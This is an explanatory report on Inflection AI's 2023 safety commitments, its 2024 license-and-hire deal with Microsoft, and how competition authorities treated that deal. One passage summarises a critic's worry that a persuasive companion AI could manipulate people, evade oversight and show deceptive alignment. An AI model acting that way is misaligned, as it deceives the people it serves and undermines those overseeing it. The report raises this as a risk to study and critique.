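# What happened to Inflection AI's White House safety commitments after its 2024 deal with Microsoft

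## What was Inflection AI, and what did Microsoft take from it in March 2024?

Inflection AI, Inc. is an artificial intelligence company that Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded in March 2022. It became known for Pi, a free chatbot designed as a personal companion. In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies made voluntary safety promises, known as the White House commitments, to the US government. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of their staff, and paid for the right to use Inflection's technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under the same name with a new chief executive and very few of its old employees.

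This was a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires most of a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Amazon, Google and Meta have since made comparable deals with other AI start-ups. Such deals create a problem for safety promises, because the people who did the start-up's work no longer work for the company that made the promises.

Most of what is public about the Inflection deal comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated it as a possible merger. The CMA's 56-page decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), sets out the agreements one by one. The CMA blacked out the sums, the headcounts and many of the reasons in the published version, so press reports have to fill some of the gaps.

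### The company before the deal

Suleyman, the chief executive, had earlier co-founded the AI lab DeepMind. Simonyan was chief scientist. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), and more than $1.5 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Verdict put its valuation at $4 billion.

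Inflection released Pi in May 2023, aiming to offer a "personal AI for everyone", and promoted its emotional intelligence as much as its accuracy. It intended users to treat Pi as a coach, confidante or sounding board. Pi ran on Inflection's own foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has the weights can run or alter the model. To train its models, Inflection worked with the chip maker NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it described as "one of the largest computing clusters in the world".

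Inflection's latest model at the time of the deal was Inflection-2.5. Whether it counted as a frontier model depends on how close to the highest capability of the time a model must be to qualify. Inflection reported relatively strong results against OpenAI's models on standard tests, and the CMA judged Pi's general intelligence and accuracy broadly comparable to those of many competitors.

Pi struggled to attract users. Inflection claimed millions of weekly users, but the CMA ranked Pi tenth out of fourteen chatbots in the UK, with less than 5% of visits, based on web traffic data for February 2024. Pi's share was flat while many rivals were growing.

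### The agreements

The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024 and a presentation to Microsoft's board dated 12 March. The companies announced the deal on 19 March, but neither described it fully. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2024), told employees that Suleyman would run a new division called Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. He added that "several members" of the Inflection team would come too, but he mentioned no license or payment. Inflection AI, in *The new Inflection* (2024), named the two departing founders but did not mention the rest of the staff.

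In exchange for a payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the soliciting and hiring of Inflection's employees. A company may have grounds to sue a competitor that poaches its staff. The CMA describes the waiver as a precondition for the job offers and the other agreements.

Microsoft then made its job offers. It told the CMA that no offer depended on how many other people accepted, and that some employees chose to stay or to work elsewhere. Those who accepted ended their contracts with Inflection and signed new ones with Microsoft. The CMA redacted the numbers but refers to "almost all of Inflection's team". Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) puts the workforce at 70 and reports that most of them left. According to Microsoft, the former Inflection team now works only on Microsoft's AI projects, chiefly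 its assistant Copilot.

The third piece was a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, meaning Microsoft could use it, while Inflection still owned it and could keep using it and license it to others. According to the CMA, the license covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots. Fortune relayed a Forbes report that no intellectual property was changing hands, which is accurate as to ownership but leaves out how much Microsoft could use.

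It is less clear whether Microsoft received copies of the model weights, because the CMA blacked out the list of what the license includes. Press accounts suggest that it did. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says the license allowed Microsoft to run Inflection's models for users. Microsoft would need the weights to do that on its own machines. Separately, Inflection announced that it would offer Inflection-2.5 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and later through other clouds.

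Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the license so its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The CMA answered that, whatever the motive, Microsoft ended up with almost all of Inflection's employees, their know-how and access to the intellectual property. Inflection still owned its technology, but models go out of date quickly, and the CMA thought the rights to an existing one were unlikely to keep their value unless a team with the right expertise continued to develop it.

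Microsoft, which had already invested in Inflection and lent it money, also raised the limit on Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.

Finally, in a transition services agreement, Microsoft agreed to assign some of the people it had just hired to give Inflection engineering and technical help when needed. The CMA redacted how long this help would last, but noted that Inflection's new employees needed it from the former ones, which suggests that much of the company's working knowledge had left with them.

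Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters. The published decision contains almost nothing on the terms, and the CMA redacted Microsoft's stated reason for wanting the capacity. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, reported that Inflection was trying to offload some of its computing power after the deal. I think the two are connected, but no published document confirms that they involve the same machines.

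### The price

The usual figure for the deal, about $650 million, comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg attributed it to a person familiar with the transaction. The South China Morning Post's version of that report, *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, divides the total into $620 million for the license and around $30 million for the waiver. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* gives the same total, in cash, and also cites an unnamed source.

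The deal probably cost Microsoft more than $650 million. The two reported parts add up to exactly that amount, which leaves nothing for the line of credit that the CMA included in its redacted total. The figure also excludes what Microsoft agreed to pay the people it hired.

It is also unclear how much investors got back. Reuters reported that Inflection was using the license fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had put in. The fee alone could not have paid every investor at that rate, since they had put in more than $1.5 billion, so either only some of them received it or Inflection had other money. Bloomberg reported, more cautiously, that investors would be "made whole".

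Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and Inflection, and a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in Inflection. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, he took no part in the portions of board and committee meetings at which Microsoft reviewed and approved the deal. Microsoft confirms the non-exclusive license in the same document but does not give a price.

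### Why both sides wanted it

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because a purchase would have brought no material synergies. It had already built and invested in Copilot, and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA blacked out Microsoft's explanation of what it did want, but Nadella wrote to employees of an "infusion of new talent" that would let Microsoft move faster. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported the company's stated reasons "to an extent" and pointed to some additional motives, which it also blacked out.

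Inflection presented the deal as a shift to business customers. It announced a plan to "lean into" its AI studio business, which would build and adapt models for companies, and said it had long planned to offer its technology to businesses. Hoffman called the deal "a good day for everyone involved" in a post quoted in *Microsoft Taps Inflection AI Co-Founders to Run Microsoft AI*.

One party, whose name is redacted, told the CMA about challenges in developing Pi to the standard needed to keep competing with leading models. It said the deal let the team continue working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while the rest of the business turned to corporate customers. Microsoft added that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for further model development. The CMA also reports that Inflection considered a business model based on corporate customers, that Suleyman wanted something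 else (redacted), and that the company then settled on the deal.

I give these accounts more weight than the announcement. The CMA found that very few of Inflection's internal documents from before the deal discussed an offering for businesses, and those few described it as secondary to the personal AI. Inflection had opened a waiting list for business customers before March 2024, but the turn to business looks more like a result of the departures than a reason for them.

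### What moved and what stayed

Inflection's internal safety team is the group of employees that matters most for the safety commitments. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), from when the company joined the White House commitments, said this team continuously tested its models. According to Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), published that October, the team reviewed models before launch and watched for misuse around the clock. It did not answer to the product or technical teams, and it could delay a launch or scrap a feature. It also worked with outside experts on red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or fail.

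No available source establishes whether Inflection's safety team went to Microsoft. The CMA lists engineers, product designers, managers, recruiters and administrators among Inflection's staff before the deal, but it redacted the main roles of those who moved and does not mention safety staff. Nadella wrote only of "engineers, researchers, and builders". Almost everyone left Inflection, so at least some of the safety team probably did too, but this is an inference from the headcount and does not show what work any of them did afterwards.

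Sean White, a former head of research and development at Mozilla, became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the March 2024 announcement. Hoffman stayed on the board. In *Redefining the Future of AI*, White wrote that May about expanding the original founders' work and called Inflection a Public Benefit Company, a type of company that commits to a public purpose as well as to profit.

Inflection AI also kept Pi. Microsoft told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred the service, its users or their data, and that it had no plan to move Pi's users to Microsoft. Inflection AI promised users that its privacy policies would remain in place and that it would not share data with third parties without users' explicit consent.

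| Moved to Microsoft | Stayed with Inflection AI, Inc. |
|---|---|
| Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of the staff | The legal entity that had made the White House commitments, and its name |
| A right to use Inflection's technology as it stood in March 2024 | Ownership of that technology, including the right to license it to others |
| The team's working knowledge of the models and of Pi | Pi, its users and their data |
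| Access to computing clusters | Reid Hoffman as a director, with Sean White as the new chief executive |

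## What exactly had Inflection promised?

Inflection AI, Inc., the company that remained after Microsoft hired its staff, had made two sets of safety promises in 2023. It joined six other companies in making the White House commitments, and it published its own promises in a blog post and a longer safety policy. The most concrete White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market, and by Inflection's own figures it released no such model before the deal. Its own promises had no such limit, but only one had a clear deadline, and there is no public sign that the company met it.

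### The eight commitments

The shared text is *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which the Biden White House released on 21 July 2023. It lists eight commitments, each with a one-line summary followed by more detail. In five of the eight, the detail restricts some or all of the promise to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope".

| Commitment | Promises covering only in-scope models | Promises without that limit |
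|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | A detailed testing regime for every major public release of a new model | Research on AI safety, including how models reach their decisions |
| 2. Information sharing | None | Joining or founding a forum to share safety standards and information on risks |
| 3. Security of model weights | Guarding unreleased weights as core intellectual property, with limited access and checks for insider threats | None |
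| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses | None |
| 5. Labels for AI-made content | Watermarks or similar marks on audio and images | Work with industry on a common technical framework |
| 6. Public reporting | A report on each significant new public model, including safety evaluations and limitations | None |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None | Empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy, protecting children |
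| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | Support for AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and for education |

An outsider could look for most of the things in the middle column, such as a published report or a bug bounty (a reward program for reporting flaws). The promises in the right column are much vaguer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that eventually signed. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on only about three-quarters of the 480 answers. They named ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreement and asked, for example, what would count as satisfactory protection of children.

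The fifth commitment barely applied to Inflection. Wang and colleagues note that its main models did not generate audio or images, and the White House exempted the default voices of AI assistants.

### The scope clause

Where the commitments "mention particular models", a scope clause restricts them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass, none of them Inflection's: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

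Outside readers noticed the limit immediately. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as forward-looking and applying only to the next generation of models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, pointed out that they would not apply to a system only as capable as GPT-4. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O’Brien considered the announcement's explicit focus on frontier models notable.

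A model was therefore in scope only if it outperformed all others. A company that was always in second place would never have an in-scope model, however capable its models became.

"Current" could mean current in July 2023, which would fix the threshold at GPT-4 as it was that summer and let later models gradually pass it, or current at the time of each new release, which would raise the threshold as the industry advances. The White House's examples fit the first meaning slightly better, since they name the models on the market that July, but the wording allows both. The White House also gave no measure of overall power and named nobody to judge it, so each company could decide for itself whether its next model counted.

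The text of the first commitment does not rule out a stricter reading that would have applied to Inflection, though the narrower reading seems more natural. The summary line promises red-teaming of "models or systems" without limiting which ones. Someone could argue that this general phrase does not refer to "particular models", so Inflection owed some red-teaming of everything it built, and only the detailed requirements were limited to in-scope releases. However, the summary line introduces the detail beneath it, and that detail is limited in scope.

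### The duration sentence

Near the top of the list, the companies state that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect.

"Intend" is a weak verb for a promise, because a company that later changes its mind can say that it described its intentions accurately at the time. The sentence is also vague about when the commitments end. It does not specify whether state or foreign regulations count, or how much they must overlap with the commitments. It also leaves unclear whether a law on a single topic, such as public reporting, would end that one commitment or leave all eight in place. These gaps became more important as governments passed AI laws.

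For Inflection the most important word is "companies", because the promises belonged to the company. The text has no provision for a company that licenses out its technology or loses its staff, and it does not mention successors, licensees or departing employees. On this wording, Inflection AI, Inc. still had all of its commitments the day after its staff left, and the departures did not extend them to anyone else.

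The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations but, as Wang and colleagues point out, it set up no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

### The September 2023 version

In September 2023 eight more companies made commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight headings and duration sentence, but a different scope clause. It covers any model that surpasses the signing company's own "current most advanced model", even if other companies already have better ones.

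This was probably because few of the newcomers were competing with GPT-4, so their model-specific promises would have covered almost nothing under the July wording. The White House loosened other parts of the text. Red-teamers now had to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and the promises on red-teaming and information sharing became subject to privacy law and contractual obligations.

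Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments", which suggests a single set of promises with one updated clause that also applied to the companies that had signed in July. They also graded every company on its flagship model, partly on the grounds that the September version names several such models, but only the July version names any.

On the better evidence, however, Inflection had probably agreed only to the July wording. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the September announcement as a "second round" of commitments from eight named companies. The September text does not mention the July signatories or record that they had accepted the change. Inflection also kept referring to the earlier version. Its October safety policy cites "the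 July voluntary commitments", and Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), which announced a new model that November, says the company was the first to sign up to the July 2023 commitments.

### Inflection's models under both wordings

Whether Inflection had any model-specific promises to keep depends on which of the two versions applies. When the company signed, Pi ran on Inflection-1, which Inflection later estimated performed at about 72% of GPT-4's level. Neither version covered Inflection-1, because it was already in use.

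On 22 November 2023, Inflection announced that it had finished training Inflection-2, which it called "the second most capable LLM in the world today" (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots). Inflection-2 did better than Google's PaLM 2 Large on most of the standard tests. On MMLU, a broad exam with questions from high school to professional level, it beat every model in the comparison except GPT-4. GPT-4 also scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (95.3 to 89.0), although Inflection cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

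By Inflection's own account, Inflection-2 beat PaLM 2 and Claude 2 but was behind GPT-4. The July wording named GPT-4 as a model to beat, so it did not cover Inflection-2. The September wording would have covered it, because Inflection described the new model as "substantially more capable than Inflection-1".

Inflection-2.5 came closer. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), from 7 March 2024, reports that the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the computing used to train it. VentureBeat's *Inflection AI launches new model for Pi chatbot, nearly matches GPT-4* gives some of the individual results:

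| Test | Inflection-2.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 86.3 | 92 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| Hungarian math exam | 63 | 68 |
| Physics GRE (graduate entrance exam) | 85th percentile | 97th percentile |

GPT-4 led on all four. The physics result depends on the method. Inflection-2.5 scored in the 85th percentile when its most common answer from eight attempts was used, and reached nearly the top score with 32 attempts. But that is one exam, and the July wording requires a model to be more powerful "overall".

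It makes little difference here whether the bar was fixed in July 2023 or rose with the industry. Inflection claimed only that Inflection-2.5 approached GPT-4 on average, and one of its coding comparisons used a GPT-4 result from May 2023. If the bar rose, Inflection-2.5 had to clear a higher one. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows language models closely, wrote on 8 March that four models released in the previous four weeks scored near or above GPT-4. In a separate note that day, Willison put Inflection-2.5 in the same class as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large, provided that Inflection's claims held up.

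The conclusion is stronger because these figures come from Inflection itself. A company's figures about its own products normally call for caution, but Inflection had a strong incentive to present its models as the best in the world and still ranked both behind GPT-4.

Under the July wording, the model-specific promises probably never covered an Inflection model before the deal. Inflection had not promised the White House a public report on Inflection-2.5 or a bug bounty for it. The promise to protect unreleased weights did not cover Inflection-2.5's weights either, and Microsoft probably received copies of them. Only the general promises applied, which were to share information, do safety research and empower its safety staff. The September wording would have covered Inflection-2.5, because it was an upgrade on everything the company had built before, and its release would have required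 a public report with safety evaluations.

### What Inflection promised in its own name

The White House text allows companies to make additional commitments, and Inflection did. In its blog post of 21 July 2023, the company presented the shared commitments more broadly than the White House had. It promised to "challenge and red-team everything", with no exception for models behind the frontier. It also promised to share with companies and governments key findings about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.

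Inflection gave a fuller statement that autumn. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas, from model evaluations to the labeling of AI-made content. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is dated 27 October, and Inflection's policy is dated 30 October.

Much of that policy describes practices that Inflection said it already had, such as the safety team's pre-launch reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. A model could not be released if it failed internal standards on harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct, explicit content and other matters. The team's monitoring used "tripwire" systems that alerted on-call staff to suspicious patterns, and the team had authority to block malicious users. Among the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues examined,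 only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that they empowered their trust and safety teams.

Inflection AI had also worked with mental health professionals on how its models handled sensitive conversations, and had begun investigating whether those models posed a biosecurity risk. Its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all training data together.

The policy was weaker in other areas. Inflection promised a "disciplined, phased approach" to scaling up its models but named no capability level at which it would stop or add safeguards. On security, it mentioned limits on access to data and code and said it could not disclose all of its measures. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for restricting access to model weights because it had not mentioned weights specifically.

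These practices also depended heavily on particular people. Blocking a launch required an independent safety team, monitoring required on-call experts, and the data review required the chief executive, who was then Suleyman. Inflection made no provision for their departure, and almost everyone left five months later.

### The G7 code and the Bletchley statement

Inflection also supported two international statements that autumn. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the company endorsed the G7 governments' code for organizations developing advanced AI. It listed the code's eleven actions and wrote that it supported them all. They include managing risks throughout a system's life, publicly reporting the system's capabilities and limitations, and protecting personal data.

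Inflection wrote that the G7 code "commits us" to establishing and upholding the highest standards, and it listed the actions without any limit on scope like the one in the White House commitments. On paper, this promise was wider than the one it had made in July, but it was less formal, because companies did not sign the G7 code as they had signed up to the White House commitments.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session at Bletchley Park on 2 November, names Inflection AI among ten industry participants. The companies and governments present recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to carry out safety testing. But the statement mostly sets out what governments planned to do, and it gives companies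 no specific task or deadline. Inflection made the more detailed Seoul commitments in May 2024, after the deal and under its new management.

### Criticism at the time

The earliest criticism came before Inflection had published its policy. In August, Leong (2023) asked an online forum, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Inflection treated safety "in a prosaic manner" and did not really engage with misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He thought Inflection's planning for misalignment was much worse than Anthropic's, OpenAI's or DeepMind's, and that the company did not seem to realize it needed a plan.

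The October policy then escaped most of the scrutiny that other companies' policies received. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored six companies, not including Inflection, against the British government's 42 recommended practices. The scores ranged from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, also reviewed companies' policies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), with contributions from Matthew Gray. Soares judged that none of the companies' policies came close to adequate. He and Gray left out Inflection because it was a late addition to the list.

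Gray later read Inflection's policy and commented on it under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. He thought Inflection said the right things about red-teaming and security but had not considered the risks of its own product. Inflection wanted to build companions that would help people grow emotionally over years or decades. He argued that an AI specializing in human psychology and in changing people's minds could use those skills to manipulate people and evade oversight. He saw a high risk of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only because it has learned that this serves its own ends. He thought AIs with these skills should not be built until much later.

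On LessWrong, which also hosts *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, another commenter replied that every company at the summit was heavily invested in psychological AI, so the problem was not specific to Inflection. Even if that is true, it does not address Gray's complaint that the policy left the subject out. Inflection's work with mental health professionals is a better answer, but only a partial one, because it dealt with whether Pi would respond well to a person in distress, not whether a persuasive system would deceive the people overseeing it.

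### Which promises Inflection kept before the deal

Less than five months passed between the October policy and the Microsoft deal, and few of Inflection's plans had dates. The clearest date was for the bug bounty, which Inflection intended to open more widely to the public before the end of 2023. It had started a closed pilot after signing the White House commitments, inviting security researchers to look for flaws, and reported that the pilot was already helping its safety team fix problems faster.

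There is no sign that Inflection launched a public bounty program by the deadline. Wang and colleagues collected public evidence up to 31 December 2024 and credited Inflection only with the closed pilot, citing the October 2023 policy. Their search was not exhaustive, and they warn that companies often remove old documents from their websites. But a public bounty program has to be visible for people to take part, so Inflection probably missed this deadline.

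The company had also planned to publish research on the psychological and social effects of personal AI "as we enter 2024". This was the part of the policy closest to Gray's concerns. Wang and colleagues found that Inflection belonged to an industry working group on AI safety, but found no evidence that the company itself had contributed to safety research.

Inflection set no date for the technical safety paper, calling it "forthcoming" in July and its "next milestone" in October. Wang and colleagues found no published safety evaluations or adversarial testing results from Inflection by the end of 2024. A technical safety paper would normally contain both, so it seems the paper never came out.

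Inflection had also said that it was putting in place a process to provide safety documentation with each new model. The release of Inflection-2.5 to all of Pi's users on 7 March 2024 was an obvious occasion to provide it. The announcement gives detailed results for math, coding, science and common sense, but on safety it claims only that Pi was designed to be safe and that the new model maintained its "extraordinary safety standards". Inflection may have written safety documentation without publishing it, but that would not have achieved much, because the promise was in the part of the policy on informing users, governments and the public.

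Inflection did keep some of its promises. Wang and colleagues credited it with publishing known limitations, working with the child-safety organization Thorn and joining a US government consortium on AI safety, but they did not separate what it did before the deal from what it did after.

The deal may explain why the safety paper never appeared, since the people who would have written it were probably among those who left. It is a poor explanation for the missed bug bounty deadline, which passed two months before the letter of intent with Microsoft.

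## Did competition authorities treat the deal as a takeover?

Three European competition authorities regarded the deal as a takeover in substance, but none blocked it. The CMA found that at least part of Inflection's business had come under Microsoft's control. The European Commission and Germany's Bundeskartellamt took a similar view but lacked the power to rule on the deal.

The CMA's investigation is the most relevant to the safety promises. Inflection made those promises as a company, but the CMA examined the work its staff did and produced the fullest official account of whether that work continued inside Microsoft. It reviewed internal documents from both companies and spoke to investors, competitors and potential customers. Suleyman also gave evidence, including a "teach-in" on Inflection's activities before the deal.

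The CMA invited comments on 24 April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and announced its decision on 4 September, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It had extended its deadline by about a month because of failures to comply with its formal demands for information.

### The legal test

The CMA can review a deal only if three conditions hold. Two or more "enterprises" must cease to be distinct, meaning they come under common ownership or control. The deal must be big enough, measured by UK turnover or by whether the combined businesses supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA must also act within four months of the deal's completion or of the main facts becoming known, whichever is later.

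Microsoft and the CMA disagreed mainly about the first condition. UK law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so a company can keep its name, shareholders and property while an enterprise it used to run passes to someone else. The law doesn't require an enterprise to have a minimum size or a particular mix of staff and assets, and the CMA gives more weight to a deal's substance than to its legal form.

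Without some limit, ordinary recruitment could count as a merger under this definition. The UK Supreme Court set a limit in its 2015 SeaFrance judgment, which concerned the assets of a former ferry operator. The court distinguished an enterprise, which is a working combination of assets, from "bare assets", which a buyer could have obtained by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market.

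To apply this distinction to Inflection, the CMA asked whether Microsoft gained more than it could have by acquiring the same things separately on the open market and, if so, whether the extra benefit existed because Inflection had already been using those things together. The CMA also looked for "economic continuity", meaning that at least some of Inflection's activities carried on under Microsoft.

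### Microsoft's arguments and the CMA's replies

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only factors of production. It accepted that the CMA should consider the arrangements as a whole, but said that what it acquired had to amount to Inflection's AI studio business, which it said had not transferred. The CMA rejected this argument and the more specific ones below.

| Microsoft's argument | The CMA's reply |
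|---|---|
| Employees resigned and accepted new jobs individually, as people do in a free labor market. | The legal route did not settle the matter, because in economic reality the core of the team moved. |
| No offer depended on other people accepting, and there was no minimum number of acceptances. | Companies compete for AI staff, so Microsoft's willingness to hire individuals was unsurprising and did not undermine the finding. |
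| Microsoft needed the license only so that its new employees could use their know-how without a lawsuit. | Microsoft ended up with almost all the employees, their know-how and access to the technology. |
| Inflection kept Pi and its technology, and controlled their commercial future. | Technology of this kind soon goes out of date without an expert team developing it. |
| Inflection's consumer and business products were inseparable, and their joint business model did not continue at Microsoft. | Part of a business is enough, and at least the consumer AI work continued. |

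The argument about individual resignations, which would be convincing if only a few people had left, does not fit the CMA's account. The CMA says Microsoft made offers to all of Inflection's employees, and only after Inflection had agreed to waive its legal claims. It also cites a letter of intent in which the two companies committed to something, now redacted, to achieve "the retention of the team", although employers do not normally help a competitor keep their departing staff together.

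Microsoft had a stronger argument about Pi. On 26 August 2024, nine days before the decision, Inflection announced a cap on free use of the chatbot while it built up its products for businesses. Microsoft told the CMA that this was further evidence that Pi's future lay with Inflection. That was true of Pi itself, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop foundation models and chatbots, and this conclusion did not depend on who ran the existing chatbot.

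### What the CMA found

On 4 September 2024 the CMA decided that two enterprises had ceased to be distinct. Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", ready to start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA thought Microsoft could not have gained such a team by recruiting the same number of people from different places. It also found that the deal let the former Inflection team continue Inflection's roadmap for consumer AI inside Microsoft, even though the team now worked on Copilot.

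Outsiders cannot easily check that finding. The CMA cites a presentation to Microsoft's board, Suleyman's remarks to Inflection's staff on 19 March and planning documents from both companies, but it redacted nearly everything it quoted from them. The published text shows that consumer product work continued, but not which projects continued or whether they included any safety work.

The CMA was inconsistent about whether hiring a team could be enough by itself to count as acquiring an enterprise. It wrote that the team's collective know-how "may be sufficient" to constitute an enterprise, then a few paragraphs later that acquiring the core team with its know-how "would be sufficient in itself". The summary of the decision uses "may", which is the safer reading and matches the CMA's general guidance that employees alone can be an enterprise if their know-how allows a particular activity to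 continue. Microsoft had also obtained the license, which the CMA said reinforced its conclusion, so the CMA did not rule on a case in which a company hired a team and took nothing else. Microsoft's access to computing clusters was not necessary to the finding.

This was also a first-stage decision, for which the CMA needed only to believe that "it is or may be the case" that a merger had taken place. The CMA then cleared the deal, so Microsoft had little reason to challenge the finding in court. The finding carries weight because the CMA had seen the internal documents, but it is not a judicial precedent.

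The CMA only narrowly had the power to review the deal. Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA relied on the web traffic data it had used to rank Pi. It put Microsoft and Inflection's combined UK share at 60–70%, counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Copilot and Pi each had no more than 5%, so without ChatGPT the combined share would have been far below the 25% threshold on this measure.

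### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA's finding that the deal was a merger allowed it to examine the deal but did not by itself justify stopping it. To take the case further, the CMA had to find a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. It considered consumer chatbots and the supply of foundation models, especially to business customers, and found no such prospect in either.

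Pi was much smaller than even the chatbot ranked just above it. Many competitors were unfamiliar with Inflection or had never assessed it, and they generally saw limited value in the emotional intelligence it had pursued. The CMA thought competitors could easily copy Pi's features if users came to value them. In its internal documents, Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors but seldom mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no evidence in them that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. The potential business customers the CMA consulted did not identify anything distinctive about Inflection's models.

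The CMA also considered whether Inflection might have become a serious competitor later. It recognized the talent of the team, particularly Suleyman and Simonyan, but found "compelling evidence of the challenges" they would have faced in achieving their ambitions. It decided not to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation and imposed no conditions.

The CMA cleared the deal because it considered Inflection a minor competitor. Inflection's team could still be valuable to Microsoft, which reportedly spent about $650 million on the deal. The clearance does not weaken the finding that part of Inflection's work continued at Microsoft.

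### The European Commission, Germany and the FTC

The European Commission could not review the deal directly because it fell below the EU's notification thresholds. However, EU merger rules allow member states to ask the Commission to examine a smaller deal that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The European Commission (2024) said on 18 September that it had invited such requests and that seven member states had made them.

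The Commission considered the deal a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger or acquisition. In its view, Microsoft had obtained all the assets needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. It also gave weight to Inflection's announcement that it would shift its focus to the AI studio business. The Commission treated the studio as a different activity, which made the transfer of the original business look more complete, although Microsoft had told the CMA that Inflection's consumer and business sides were inseparable.

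Then the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 3 September, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that a member state cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission made no decision. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explained that the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and that ACM did not yet have the power to examine such deals.

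German law also has a threshold based on the price of a deal, which is meant to catch purchases of young companies with little revenue. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) reports that the price exceeded €400 million, enough to meet that part of the test. The authority concluded that hiring the workforce and licensing the key technology amounted to "a de facto takeover of Inflection by Microsoft". But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in November 2024 without assessing the effect on competition.

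The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The FTC does not appear to have published any finding.

There is no sign that any of these authorities asked what would happen to Inflection's safety commitments, and none attached safety conditions to the deal. In the CMA's published decision, safety appears only as something AI products compete on, like price and speed. The Commission and the Bundeskartellamt do not mention it in their statements. The redactions could conceal questions about the commitments, but the CMA's task was to protect competition, and it found no competition problem that would call for conditions. The finding that an enterprise had moved did not transfer Inflection's promises to Microsoft, because successor liability, the law on when a buyer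 inherits obligations, is a separate matter.

### Policy on license-and-hire deals in 2025 and 2026

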